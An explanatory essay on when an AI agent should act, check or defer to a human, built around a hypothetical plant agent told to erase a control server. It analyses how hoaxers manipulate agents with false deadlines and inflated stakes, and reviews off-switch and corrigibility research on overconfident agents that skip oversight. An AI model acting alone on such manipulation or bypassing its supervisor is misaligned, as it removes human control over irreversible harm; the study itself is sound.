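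An exploding offer has two opposing effects on sales. Some buyers who would have found something better buy at once, while others leave and can't return when the alternative disappoints them. *Exploding offers and buy-now discounts* (Armstrong and Zhou, 2011) gives the example of a buyer who receives two offers in turn, each equally likely to be worth 1, 8 or 9 to her. If she can return to the first seller, she takes the better offer, and he makes the sale half the time. If she can't, she compares his offer with the second offer's average value of 6 and accepts an 8 or a 9, so he makes the sale two-thirds of the time. The average value she gets falls from 7.78 to 7.67. An exploding offer increases the seller's sales only when the average value is below the median, as it is here, but it always harms the buyer.

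In the 2013 model, an exploding offer raises the seller's profit when the demand curve is concave, and a discount for buying immediately does so under milder conditions. In one worked example, the best such discount raises profit by 13% and the share of customers who buy without looking elsewhere from 20% to 70%. An exploding offer raises that share to 100%, but compared with letting buyers return, it earns the seller no more and leaves buyers about 6% worse off.

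Prices can rise too. Armstrong and Zhou's slides of the same title (2011) give an example with two competing sellers, in which looking around costs nothing and no buyer would pay more than 1. When both sellers switch to exploding offers, the price rises from 0.41 to 0.45. The share of people who buy immediately rises from 41% to 73%, and the share who buy nothing rises from 17% to 27%. Buyers pay more for products that suit them less, and the sellers' combined profit falls.

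An urgent claim is like an exploding offer because the sender gains if the agent decides before learning what a check would show. A false deadline works only on people who believe it, but Armstrong and Zhou note that a seller can often profit from one if some buyers are gullible. They add that when a seller knows how good the alternative is, a shrewd buyer may learn something from the seller's refusal to let her come back later. The agent makes the same kind of inference when it lowers its estimate of *p* because the sender says there is "no time to check".

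But the two cases differ in three ways. A seller can make his deadline true by turning away anyone who comes back, whereas a hoaxer usually can't make the valve open in five minutes, so the agent may discover that the deadline was false just by waiting. The buyer knows what the product is worth to her and is unsure only about the alternative, while the agent doesn't know whether erasing the server would do any good. A seller who turns people away also loses some sales, which restrains him. A hoaxer has an even stronger reason to invent a deadline, because a check would rarely have helped him and he loses almost nothing by preventing one.

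The legal remedies for sales pressure only partly apply here. Since 2005, an EU directive has banned sellers from falsely stating that an offer will last only a very short time. Armstrong and Zhou point out that the word "falsely" seems to permit such an offer if the seller really does refuse to sell later. Many countries also require a cooling-off period, in which the buyer can cancel. An erasure can't be undone, so at the plant the waiting period would have to come before it. The operator could delay every order to erase the server by a few minutes so that the supervisor could stop it, but whenever the claim was true, the delay would lose some of the benefit of erasing the server.

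### Stakes that the sender can inflate

The sender can also exaggerate the danger. At *p* = 5%, a claimed benefit of 1,000 strengthens the case for checking. But if he claims 10,000, erasing at once is worth 462 and checking is worth 425. The benefit is now so large that the risk of losing 15% of it by waiting outweighs the 95% chance of a needless erasure.

The agent switches when the claimed benefit reaches about 5,070. A sender who also convinces the agent that there is no time to check needs to claim only a little over 760. If the agent can disconnect the server while it checks, the sender needs to claim more than 37,000. These safeguards raise the figure the sender needs, but he can always type a larger one, so checking alone doesn't protect the agent from unlimited claims.

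### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes an extreme version of this problem, in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to kill an unimaginable number of people. Yudkowsky worried about an AI that bases each hypothesis's probability on the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, with each extra bit halving the probability. A very short program can produce an enormous number, so the threatened harm can grow much faster than its probability shrinks. The AI's decisions would then depend on tiny differences between tiny probabilities.

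*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) replaces the threat with a promise. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to pay back many times its contents the next day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents. Pascal replies that he would believe a promise of 100 livres much more readily than one of 20,000.

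The mugger then claims to have magic powers and asks how likely it is that he has them and will keep any promise he makes, however large. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for Pascal's wallet, which is worth one happy day. The expected gain is nearly 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

Pascal arguably erred by naming one probability before he knew how much he was being promised. The agent at the plant makes the same mistake if it assigns a 5% probability to warnings in general and then multiplies that by whatever benefit the sender claims.

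#### Letting the probability fall as the stakes rise

Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, notes that the mugger never objects to Pascal's earlier reasoning that a larger promise is harder to believe. It makes sense to apply that reasoning at the plant, because serious disasters are rarer than minor ones, while a hoaxer can name a large figure as easily as a small one. The table compares an agent that keeps *p* at 5% with one whose *p* falls in proportion to the claimed benefit.

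| Claimed benefit | Erase now, *p* fixed | Check first, *p* fixed | Erase now, *p* falling | Check first, *p* falling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −33 | 4.25 | −33 | 4.25 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 42.5 | −34.8 | 4.25 |
| 10,000 | 462 | 425 | −35 | 4.25 |

When *p* falls this steeply, the sender gains nothing by exaggerating, and checking is still worthwhile. A smaller fall would also be enough, since checking beats erasing at once for a claimed benefit of 10,000 as long as *p* is below about 2.6%.

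The economist Robin Hanson suggested a general argument for why the probability should fall in proportion to the stakes. Only a few people can ever decide the fate of a given million people by themselves, so the chance that you are one of them is roughly a few in a million. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* adds that if the probability falls more slowly than the stakes rise, the mugger can always win by naming a larger figure. If it falls faster, a person might refuse one demand for $20 but accept 2,000 separate demands for a penny with the same total payoff.

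The objection to this rule is that no evidence could convince you of a large enough claim. *Pascal’s Muggle* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes a mugger who offers to save a googolplex of lives (1 followed by a googol of zeros) and tears a burning hole in the sky to prove his powers. His victim still refuses, because no human experience could supply enough evidence to overcome odds of a googolplex to one. The victim later rejects a well-supported theory of physics because it implies that our descendants could create that many people. *Notes on Pascal’s Mugging* raises a more ordinary objection. Under the rule, we would start by assuming that humanity has almost no chance of affecting global warming, because it would affect so many future people.

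Yudkowsky nevertheless knows of no better candidate than a penalty of this kind combined with one for complexity. At the plant, the figures are small enough for evidence to overcome the penalty. For a claimed benefit of 10,000, *p* starts at 0.05%, but two independent confirmations as reliable as the sensors would raise it to about 14%, far above the break-even probability of 0.4% for a benefit that large.

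#### Adjusting for weak evidence

Holden Karnofsky reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), published by the charity evaluator GiveWell. He objects to ranking charities by rough estimates without asking how well supported each estimate is. For example, a restaurant with three reviews averaging five stars shouldn't outrank one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. He describes a beer-rating site that in effect gives every beer ten imaginary average reviews, so a few enthusiasts can't lift an unknown beer to the top.

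He treats a claim about an action's value as a noisy measurement. Suppose experience suggests that the values of actions follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone claims that this action is worth X, but the claim is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of X. Bayes' rule weights the claim and the earlier belief by the inverse of their variances, which gives

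adjusted value = (X × 1/X²) / (1 + 1/X²) = X / (X² + 1)

A claim of 1 has an adjusted value of 0.5, a claim of 10 about 0.1, and a claim of 100 about 0.01. The bigger an unsupported claim is, the less it should count. Better evidence can raise its adjusted value. If the error on the claim of 100 were reduced to 1, its adjusted value would be 50.

*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* objects that the result comes mostly from assuming a bell curve. That assumption makes a value ten standard deviations above the mean about 10²² times less likely than an average one, which practically rules out large values before anyone looks at the evidence.

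The same essay gives an example without a bell curve, in which an invention has a 50% chance of returning 1 and a 1 in 10,000 chance of returning 100. An unreliable analysis then reports a return of 100, which makes the large return four times as likely relative to the small one. Even so, the large return contributes only 4 units of expected value for every 50 from the small one. But if the large return were 10,000 with the same probability, it would contribute eight times as much as the small one. So the adjustment protects only someone who already thinks that very large effects are very rare.

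The essay also warns against counting the same doubts twice. The agent's 5% already accounts for most warnings like this one being false, so the agent shouldn't discount the claim again for that reason. But an unusually large claimed benefit is new information and can justify a lower figure.

#### Limiting how much an outcome can count

A third approach is to cap utility, so that no outcome can be worth more than a fixed amount. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* finds the cap hard to choose. If it is too high, the mugger can still succeed, and if it is too low, the agent stops caring about gains that matter.

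The same problem arises with the plant. A bound of 5,000 barely protects the agent at *p* = 5%, where checking is worth 212.5 and erasing at once is worth 212. At *p* = 10% it fails, because erasing at once is worth 464 and checking only 425. The bound would also make the agent count a disaster of 20,000 units as 5,000.

Ignoring small probabilities is worse. *Notes on Pascal’s Mugging* describes someone who treats any probability up to 1 in 20 as zero. He will accept a bet on a 20-sided die that pays him a penny on 19 faces and takes everything he has on the other. An agent with that rule would also dismiss every warning with a *p* = 5% chance of being true, including the five in a hundred that are true.

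The operator can instead use facts about the plant to limit the claimed benefit. It knows how many people are on shift, what the tanks hold and who lives nearby, so it can work out beforehand the most harm that erasing the control server could prevent. The agent would then ignore any higher figure in a message, while still giving full weight to every person the plant could hurt. This works less well when the claimed harm is outside the plant or far in the future. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* constructs a mugging from plausible facts about the long-term future, without magic, so an agent can't rely on extravagant claims sounding absurd.

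### What a known policy attracts

One reader replied to Yudkowsky that if large enough numbers could determine his decisions, anyone could exploit him "once word gets around". How an agent handles urgent claims likewise affects how many false ones it receives.

According to *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, committing in advance to ignore all blackmail removes the version of the mugging that relies on a threat, but not Bostrom's version, which relies on a promise. An urgent claim differs from both because the sender says that somebody else will do the harm. Ignoring warnings won't make a real intruder give up. An agent that committed to ignoring them would deter hoaxers but lose every chance to stop an attack. Committing to check first can also deter hoaxers, while keeping most of the benefit of responding to real warnings.

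Suppose the agent receives 19 false claims for every true one, so *p* is 5%. If a reputation for acting at once doubles the number of false claims, *p* falls to 1 in 39, or 2.6%. Acting at once on every claim then loses 1,420 units per true claim, up from 660. The average loss per message rises only from 33 to about 36, so an agent that looked only at the average would miss most of the damage.

At 5% the agent shouldn't have acted at once anyway. When the evidence is strong, its reputation can change which choice is better. If four claims in five are true, erasing the server at once all five times is worth 4 × 100 − 40 = 360, and checking first is worth 4 × 85 = 340. But if a reputation for haste attracts one more false claim, erasing at once is worth only 320, and the agent would have done better with a reputation for checking.

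Senders can test an agent and tell others what worked, and many agents may run on the same model, so a policy of acting at once may attract more false claims. When choosing a policy, the agent or its operator should therefore use the value of *p* that the policy would produce. Acting at once beats checking only if it attracts fewer than 15 false claims for every 40 true ones. The agent's choice can't change whether today's message is true, so if nobody will ever learn how the agent responded, it should act at once at *p* = 80%.

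#### When do false claims stop paying?

Let G be what the sender gains if the agent erases the server on a false claim, *k* the cost of sending one, and *q* the probability that a false claim succeeds. Sending it pays when

*q* × G > *k*

The table assumes that G is 40 and *k* is 1, so false claims stop paying once *q* is below 2.5%.

| What the agent is known to do | Chance that a false claim succeeds | Sender's expected profit |
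|---|---|---|
| Erase the server at once | 100% | 39 |
| Erase it only if the sensors confirm the claim | 5% | 1 |
| Erase it only if the sensors and an independent witness confirm the claim | 0.25% | −0.9 |

The sensors alone are accurate enough to help the agent but not to deter this sender. The operator could add a second check or penalize failed attempts. If the operator traced one in ten failed attempts and each traced sender lost 20 units, the expected penalty per attempt would be 1.9 units, which would deter him even if the agent read only the sensors. Stopping someone who gains much more from the erasure, or who can tamper with the sensors, would take stronger measures.

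The policy also has to cover messages that say there is no time to check. If the agent skips the check just because the sender says so, a hoaxer can raise *q* back to 100% by adding that claim to the message.

Deterrence won't remove every false claim, because a faulty monitoring script doesn't respond to incentives. If 9 of the 19 false claims come from scripts and all the hoaxers give up, *p* rises from 5% to 10%. If nearly all the false claims came from hoaxers, deterring them would leave warnings that were almost all true, and each check would seem like a pointless delay. But if the agent then stopped checking, the hoaxers would have a reason to return.

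Honest senders can adapt as well. Someone who knows that the agent will check can save time by naming the valve, the account and the log entry. A hoaxer who gives equally specific details makes it easier for the agent to discover that the claim is false.

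## How far should an agent trust its own judgement that it must act?

An agent that allows for dishonest senders can still reach the wrong conclusion. It may misread a log, underestimate the damage from an erasure, or believe a forged record. Even if it has weighed everything it knows and concluded that it should erase the server, it can still defer to the shift supervisor. Whether it should defer depends on how often the agent is wrong, how often she is, and how much harm an intruder could do before she answers.

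### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled this choice with a robot and a human. The robot wants whatever is best for the human, but it doesn't know how much a particular action is worth to her. It can:

- act at once, without giving her a chance to stop it
- tell her what it plans to do and wait, so that she can either allow the action or switch the robot off
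- switch itself off, which is worth 0

Suppose she knows the action's value, U, and always chooses correctly. She allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0). Compared with the better of the other two choices, the robot gains

min(P(U > 0) × average gain when U > 0, P(U < 0) × average loss when U < 0)

Waiting is never worse for the robot than switching itself off or acting, and it is better than both whenever the action might turn out either good or bad.

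At the plant, with *p* = 50%, erasing the server is equally likely to be worth +100 or −40. Acting at once is worth 30. If a supervisor who knows the truth decides, the agent gets 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50. The gain of 20 equals the value of a perfect check because her decision serves as one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise compare their result with the theorem about free evidence. Deferring is still better for a confident agent, since at *p* = 90% it is worth 90 and acting is worth 86.

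In the game, the human has the advantage because she knows her own preferences. At the plant, everyone wants the workers to be safe and the uncertainty is about the intruder, so the result applies only if the supervisor can find out something about the valve that the agent can't. Her answer must also depend on whether the claim is true. If she decided by tossing a coin, deferring would be worth 15, half as much as acting.

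### When the supervisor makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone to show the toddler an off switch. They therefore also consider a human who sometimes chooses wrongly, mostly when little is at stake. The human allows an action worth U with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)), and is less reliable when β is larger. If β is 50, she approves the erasure for 88% of true claims and 31% of false ones, and deferring is worth about 38. If β is 100, she approves it for 73% of true claims and 40% of false ones, and deferring is worth about 28, so the agent would do slightly better to act.

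Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dropped the assumption that her mistakes follow a particular curve. The proof of their main theorem shows that five numbers are enough to settle the choice. At the plant, they are *p*, B, C and two measures of the supervisor's accuracy. Let *a* be the probability that she approves the erasure when the claim is true, and *r* the probability that she refuses it when the claim is false. Then

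value of deferring = *p* × *a* × B − (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*) × C

If she is right 80% of the time in both cases and *p* is 50%, this comes to 40 − 4 = 36, which is still better than 30. Deferring stops being the better choice when her accuracy falls below about 71%.

Refusing a given share of true claims lowers a supervisor's value more than approving the same share of false ones. A supervisor who recognises every false claim but refuses 40% of true ones is worth 30, no better than having no supervisor. One who approves every true claim but recognises only 30% of false ones is worth 36.

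The accuracy she needs also depends on how sure the agent already is:

| Probability that the claim is true | Best choice without her | Accuracy above which deferring is better |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Decline | 88% |
| 29% (break-even) | Either | 50% |
| 50% | Erase | 71% |
| 80% | Erase | 91% |
| 90% | Erase | 96% |

In the first row, an agent that would otherwise leave the server alone shouldn't hand the decision to someone who approves one in five false claims. It can decline the erasure and still tell her about the warning.

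The 71% figure is also the reliability at which the supervisor's refusal lowers *p* from 50% to 29%, the break-even probability. If she were less reliable, an agent that treated her answer only as evidence would erase the server even after she refused. By Good's theorem, consulting her in this way can't lower the expected value if asking takes no time or other resources, whereas obeying her can. But an agent that overrules her whenever its own calculations favour doing so depends on those calculations being right.

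### Agents that are too sure of themselves

When the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that its gain from waiting is

σ² × (how strongly her choice responds to U) − |μ| × (probability that she overrules the robot)

Here μ is the robot's average estimate of U, and σ² is the variance, which measures its uncertainty. The first term shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if the human overruled it at random. An agent with no uncertainty therefore considers only the harm that a fallible human might do by stopping it.

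Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, reached the same conclusion with a robot that estimates a human's preferences from her answers about which options she prefers, such as how much butter to put in a risotto. They prove that deferring to a human who makes mistakes is never the best choice for a robot with no uncertainty. In 1,000 simulations with 30 imperfect answers each, a robot that used only its single best estimate of her preferences never deferred.

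They add that when communication carries a penalty, a robot with no uncertainty won't defer even to a human who is always right, because it expects to learn nothing from her. They advise people who want a working off switch not to penalise communication. At the plant, an operator who marked the agent down for every call to the supervisor would give it a reason to stop calling.

An overconfident agent can act when it should defer. Suppose it believes that *p* is 90%, but only half of the claims that look this convincing are true. At 90%, it defers only to a supervisor who is right at least 96% of the time, so it acts without consulting one who is right 95% of the time. Acting yields 30 on average, whereas deferring would have yielded 46.5.

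Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot is most valuable when its uncertainty matches the evidence. An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but an underconfident one is ineffective, so making an agent doubt everything is not a solution.

### A supervisor who is slow, absent or less informed

In the original game, the supervisor answers immediately. If 85% of the benefit remains by the time the agent reaches her, deferring to a perfect supervisor at *p* = 50% is worth 42.5. Deferring to one who is right 80% of the time is worth 34 − 4 = 30, the same as acting at once, so any further delay makes acting at once better.

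The supervisor may not answer. If the agent leaves the server alone whenever it can't reach her, deferring to a perfect supervisor beats acting at once only if she answers more than 71% of the time. If it treats silence as permission and erases the server late, she needs to answer only 38% of the time. But treating silence as permission gives an attacker a reason to send his message at 4 a.m. or jam the telephone first. The operator could instead name a second person. If each of the two has an independent 60% chance of answering, calling both at once reaches at least one of them 84% of the time.

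#### When each side knows something different

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) found that an agent can do better by sometimes acting without asking, even if the human is perfectly rational and asking her takes no time or effort. In their example, a human wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only her assistant knows whether its deletion code works with 1.0 or 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely.

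| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If it runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 7/4. So the assistant should act alone when a mistake would be mild and wait when it would be severe, as with erasing a server.

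Garber and colleagues also show that if one side knows everything the other does, that side can make the decision alone. In some of their examples, though, giving the human more information makes the agent defer less often, not more, and partial communication can have the same effect. If the agent can tell the human everything it has seen, she can safely make every decision.

Suppose the agent at the plant has concluded from the login records that *p* is 80%, while the supervisor knows only that nineteen in twenty such warnings are false. She refuses, and the agent gives up an action worth 72. If it sends her the records along with the request, she can reach 80% too. But if somebody has forged the records, they will mislead both of them, so it helps if she can also see the valve.

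#### Requests that don't tell the supervisor anything

The operator also needs a reason to take the request seriously. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot that is about to grab an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is failing, which makes the grab worth −840. The operator can't see this. She believes there is a 30% chance of a hazard like this and a 70% chance that the grab is safe and worth 430, so for her the grab has an expected value of +49. She would intervene only if she put the chance of a hazard above 34%.

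If the robot asks and she sticks to her 30% estimate, she tells it to go ahead. Since the robot expects this and asking costs 100, it doesn't ask, and the shelf collapses. If both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she can infer the hazard from its request and stop the robot. If it asked about every grab, her estimate would stay at 30%.

Tong's model builds on *The Oversight Game* (2025), in which an agent repeatedly chooses whether to act or ask. The off-switch game is a special case of this setup, but the agent in *The Oversight Game* accepts oversight because of rewards it has learned rather than because it is unsure what the human wants.

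### Asking for help when mistakes are permanent

An agent that makes many decisions over several years can't learn by trial and error if one error can cause a disaster. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied how often such an agent must ask for help. In each situation, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some chance of causing a catastrophe, and the agent never observes that chance. It can rely only on what the mentor shows it and on the assumption that an action the mentor considers right in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one.

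Their first theorem is bleak. In the worst case, an agent that asks on a shrinking share of steps becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would never cause one. The argument is roughly this:

1. Divide the possible situations into many groups, so that knowing the right action in one group tells the agent nothing about the others.
2. An agent that seldom asks will never have asked in most of the groups. It has to guess there, and about half its guesses are wrong.
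3. Each wrong action is only slightly dangerous, but the agent takes so many of them that a catastrophe becomes nearly certain.

For example, suppose an agent takes a million steps, spread evenly over 10,000 groups, and each wrong action has an average 1 in 40,000 risk of causing catastrophe. If the agent asks 1,000 questions, it learns about at most 1,000 groups. It will take about 450,000 wrong actions in the rest, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

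The second main result is more hopeful. If the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn by standard methods, the agent can ask for help on a shrinking share of steps while its risk of catastrophe falls towards the mentor's. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm mostly follows whichever policies have agreed best with the mentor so far. It asks for help occasionally at random, and whenever the situation differs too much from those in which she has approved the action it is about to take.

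An agent can ask questions on an ever smaller share of steps and still ask a great many. The bound on the number of questions grows in proportion to T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms, where T is the number of steps and n is the number of measurements that describe a situation. After a million steps, the bound is 10% of steps for one measurement and about 72% for ten. An agent that reads messages, logs and sensors would need far more than ten measurements.

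*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also do useful work. It illustrates the difficulty with a choice between two unknown actions, one of which leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. Without help, the agent can't tell which is which. Some earlier research judged an agent only on how well it did after its mistakes, so an agent that chose the bad action and then did as well as it still could would count as a success. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place and might never have made that choice.

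Asking when a situation is unfamiliar suits the plant case well, because few agents will have much experience of erasing control servers on a stranger's advice. But the theorems assume that the mentor always answers before the agent has to act, which is doubtful when a claim is urgent. They also assume that similar situations call for similar actions. But a skilful forger makes a false warning look like a true one, so an agent that judges familiarity by appearance may decide that it doesn't need to ask.

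### The best-looking option is probably overrated

An agent that compares several options and picks the one with the highest estimated value has a further reason to doubt its conclusion. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the chosen option will tend to turn out worse than estimated, even if no single estimate is biased. Every estimate contains some error, and an option is more likely to be picked if its error makes it look better than it is.

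Suppose the agent considers three drastic steps, such as erasing the server, cutting the power and revoking every password. Each is really worth −10, compared with 0 for declining to act. The agent's estimates are correct on average, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 20. If it considered only one step, it would have a 31% chance of wrongly preferring that step to declining. With three, the chance that at least one looks better than declining is 67%. The highest of the three estimates averages about +7, compared with a true value of −10.

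Smith and Winkler's remedy works like the GiveWell essay's adjustment for weak evidence. Suppose the true values of drastic steps have a mean of −10 and a standard deviation of 10, and the error in the agent's estimate has a standard deviation of 20. The agent should move only a fifth of the way from −10 towards its estimate, because 10² / (10² + 20²) = 0.2. An estimate of +30 becomes −10 + 0.2 × 40 = −2, so the agent should decline. An agent's estimate for a step that nobody has tried will usually be rough, so it needs a large correction.

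### Many agents, one mistake

The same selection happens among agents. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which every member wants the best for everyone and any member can take some step alone. If each member acts on their own estimate, the group takes the step if its most optimistic member thinks it is worthwhile. A larger group is more likely to include someone whose estimate is badly wrong.

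Suppose 300 independent copies of the agent each receive a false warning, and each has a 1% chance of being fooled into a needless erasure. The chance of at least one such erasure is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. To bring that down to 1%, each copy could be fooled by only about one false warning in 30,000. If each copy still had a 1% chance of being fooled, but a human had to approve every erasure and wrongly approved one mistaken request in twenty, independently each time, the chance would be about 14%.

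Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that members of such a group should be less willing to act alone. Members could discuss the decision first, or leave it to the group or to someone with authority over it. A member who can't do either should consider what being the only one to act would imply about its judgement. If 299 equally well-informed copies have seen the same warning and left their servers alone, the 300th has strong evidence that it has misjudged the situation.

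Copies of one model are not independent, though, because they have had the same training, and a message that fools one will often fool the others. If their errors coincided perfectly, there would be a 99% chance that none of the 300 acted and a 1% chance that they all did. The average number of needless erasures would still be three, as with independent errors, but a plant operator can probably recover from losing three servers more easily than from losing 300 at once. Correlation also makes agreement between copies weak evidence, for the same reason that a repeated warning adds little, and it weakens the evidence from the other 299 copies' inaction. An agent that wants a second opinion should get it from a human or an instrument, or at least from a different model.

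### A standing rule or a fresh calculation?

An agent could include all of this in its calculations and decide case by case whether to defer. Or it could follow a standing rule never to take an irreversible step without approval.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) shows how to build such a rule into an agent's goals. The agent has five separate goals, with deference first and ordinary usefulness last, and the weights on the first four are large enough that usefulness can't outweigh them. As a simplified example with two goals, suppose usefulness can range from −100 to +100, so acting instead of waiting can gain at most 200. If the agent scores +101 on deference for waiting and −101 for acting alone, it loses 202 by acting, so it always waits, however large a disaster the sender describes.

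Unlike the agents in Garber and colleagues' model, this one waits regardless of what it and the human each know or how often the human errs. But Nayebi proves that an agent can meet the standard conditions for accepting human correction and still do more harm than good. To show that his own design does no net harm on average, he has to assume that the human stops the agent whenever its action looks worse than switching it off, and that switching it off isn't harmful on average.

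In the plant example, suppose the agent is 90% sure that the claim is true, the supervisor is always right, and 85% of the benefit survives the wait for her answer. Her answer is then equivalent to the slow but perfect check considered earlier. If the 90% is accurate, a rule that the agent must wait for her answer loses 9.5 compared with acting at once. But if a skilled liar produced the evidence and the true probability is 5%, the rule gains 37.25. The rule is therefore better on average if more than about one in five of the agent's confident conclusions come from deception of this kind.

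An agent that knew how often its confident conclusions resulted from deception could adjust for it. If one in five did, the real probability that such a conclusion is correct would be 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 5% = 73%, at which acting at once and checking first are equally good. So a perfect calculation would do at least as well as the rule. The case for the rule is that the agent may not know how often others deceive it, and whoever wrote the message may also have given it reasons to think this case is different.

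Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, set out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. They generally prefer judgement to rules, because rules can't anticipate every situation. They think rules make most sense when errors are very costly, when individual judgement may not be reliable enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. All three conditions apply to erasing a control server on a stranger's word. They also want Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight, such as an instruction to stop, even if it is confident in its reasoning. An agent that followed this would obey a supervisor who told it to leave the server alone, but this wouldn't require it to always ask her first.

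OpenAI's Model Spec addresses irreversible steps more directly, telling models to take extra care with tools whose effects are difficult or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. When two of its highest-level principles conflict, the model should default to inaction. Instructions in quoted text or tool output also have no authority unless a higher-level instruction grants them authority. If the warning reached the agent that way, the agent could treat it as evidence of an intruder but not as an order to erase anything.

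Too much deferral also does harm. Askell and colleagues write that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'", and that Anthropic considers the risks of excessive caution as real as the risks of harm. If the supervisor at the plant is slow or often refuses true claims, an intruder will sometimes open the valve. Frequent requests also use up her attention. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) warns that a human who has to approve every output may start approving them routinely, which provides no oversight. Asking a supervisor who approves everything would only delay the erasure.

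A deferral rule therefore works best if it covers few actions. The agent can read sensors and disconnect the server for a few minutes on its own judgement, and ask only before steps that nobody can undo. The same paper describes anticipatory oversight, in which people decide before a system starts running what it may do. Before anyone claims that the valve is about to open, a plant operator could use it to settle which steps need approval, who can approve them at night, and whether there are any exceptions.

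## How can an AI agent estimate whether to ask, check or proceed?

The formulas in the earlier sections need values for *p*, B, C and the accuracy of a check, but an agent built on a language model starts with only text, such as a request, some records and perhaps a warning. Several research groups have tried to estimate these values by prompting the model for probabilities and then doing the arithmetic separately.

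### One algorithm, step by step

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, wrote a procedure of this kind for agents that receive incomplete requests, such as "book a flight to London" from someone who hasn't mentioned a budget. At each turn, the agent either asks the user a question or commits to an action. It chooses like this:

1. It lists the possible states of the world, such as the diseases a patient might have, and prompts the language model for the probability of each.
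2. It calculates the expected utility of every available action. The highest of these is the value of acting now.
3. It prompts the model for a few questions that have a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no.
4. For each question, the model predicts how the user would answer in each possible state. Weighting the predictions by the probabilities from step 1 gives the chance of each answer.
5. The agent adds each possible answer to the conversation as if the user had given it, prompts the model for new probabilities, and finds the best action under them.
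6. It averages the values of those best actions over the possible answers, then subtracts the value of acting now and the cost of asking.
7. If the best question has a positive net value, the agent asks it and starts again with the real answer. Otherwise it takes the best action.

The agent can apply this procedure to the plant's sensors. At *p* = 5%, acting now is worth 0 and choosing after the sensor reading is worth 2.6, so the agent should read the sensors if doing so would lose less than 2.6 in value.

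The cost of checking is harder to fit into the rule. In the experiments, each question has the same cost whatever the truth is. At the plant, a perfect check that takes a few minutes loses 15 units if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so its expected cost is 0.75 at *p* = 5% and 13.5 at *p* = 90%. An agent that always subtracted 7.5, the right figure for *p* = 50%, would skip the check at 5%, even though the check has a net value of 4.25 there. Dong and colleagues note that the same rule can use other cost functions, so a designer could make the cost vary with *p*.

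### Comparison with simpler rules

They tested the algorithm on four tasks, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In two guessing games, the agent asked yes-or-no questions to identify one of 100 animals, for a reward of 1, or one of 15 diseases, for a reward of 10. In the third task, it saw five of a user's past flight choices and predicted the next one. In the fourth, it shopped online for someone whose request left out details such as size or brand.

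The alternatives were to ask nothing, to ask a fixed number of questions, to let the model judge when it had asked enough, or to keep asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. The researchers tried several values for the fixed number and the threshold, then compared the algorithm with the best of them. The table shows the combined scores for the guessing games with Gemini.

| Cost per question | Algorithm | Best alternative |
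|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 (confidence threshold of 90%) |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 (confidence threshold of 90%) |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 (five questions) |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 (confidence threshold of 50%) |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (no questions) |

The algorithm did well without any tuning until the penalty for each question became large, when it asked too many. At the highest penalty, the agent would have done better to ask nothing. When the penalty was close to zero, an agent that always used its full allowance of questions did just as well as the algorithm. With GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.01, that agent scored 14.40 and the algorithm scored 14.14. Dong and colleagues claim that the algorithm matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, but their tables show it behind in at least five, three of them narrowly.

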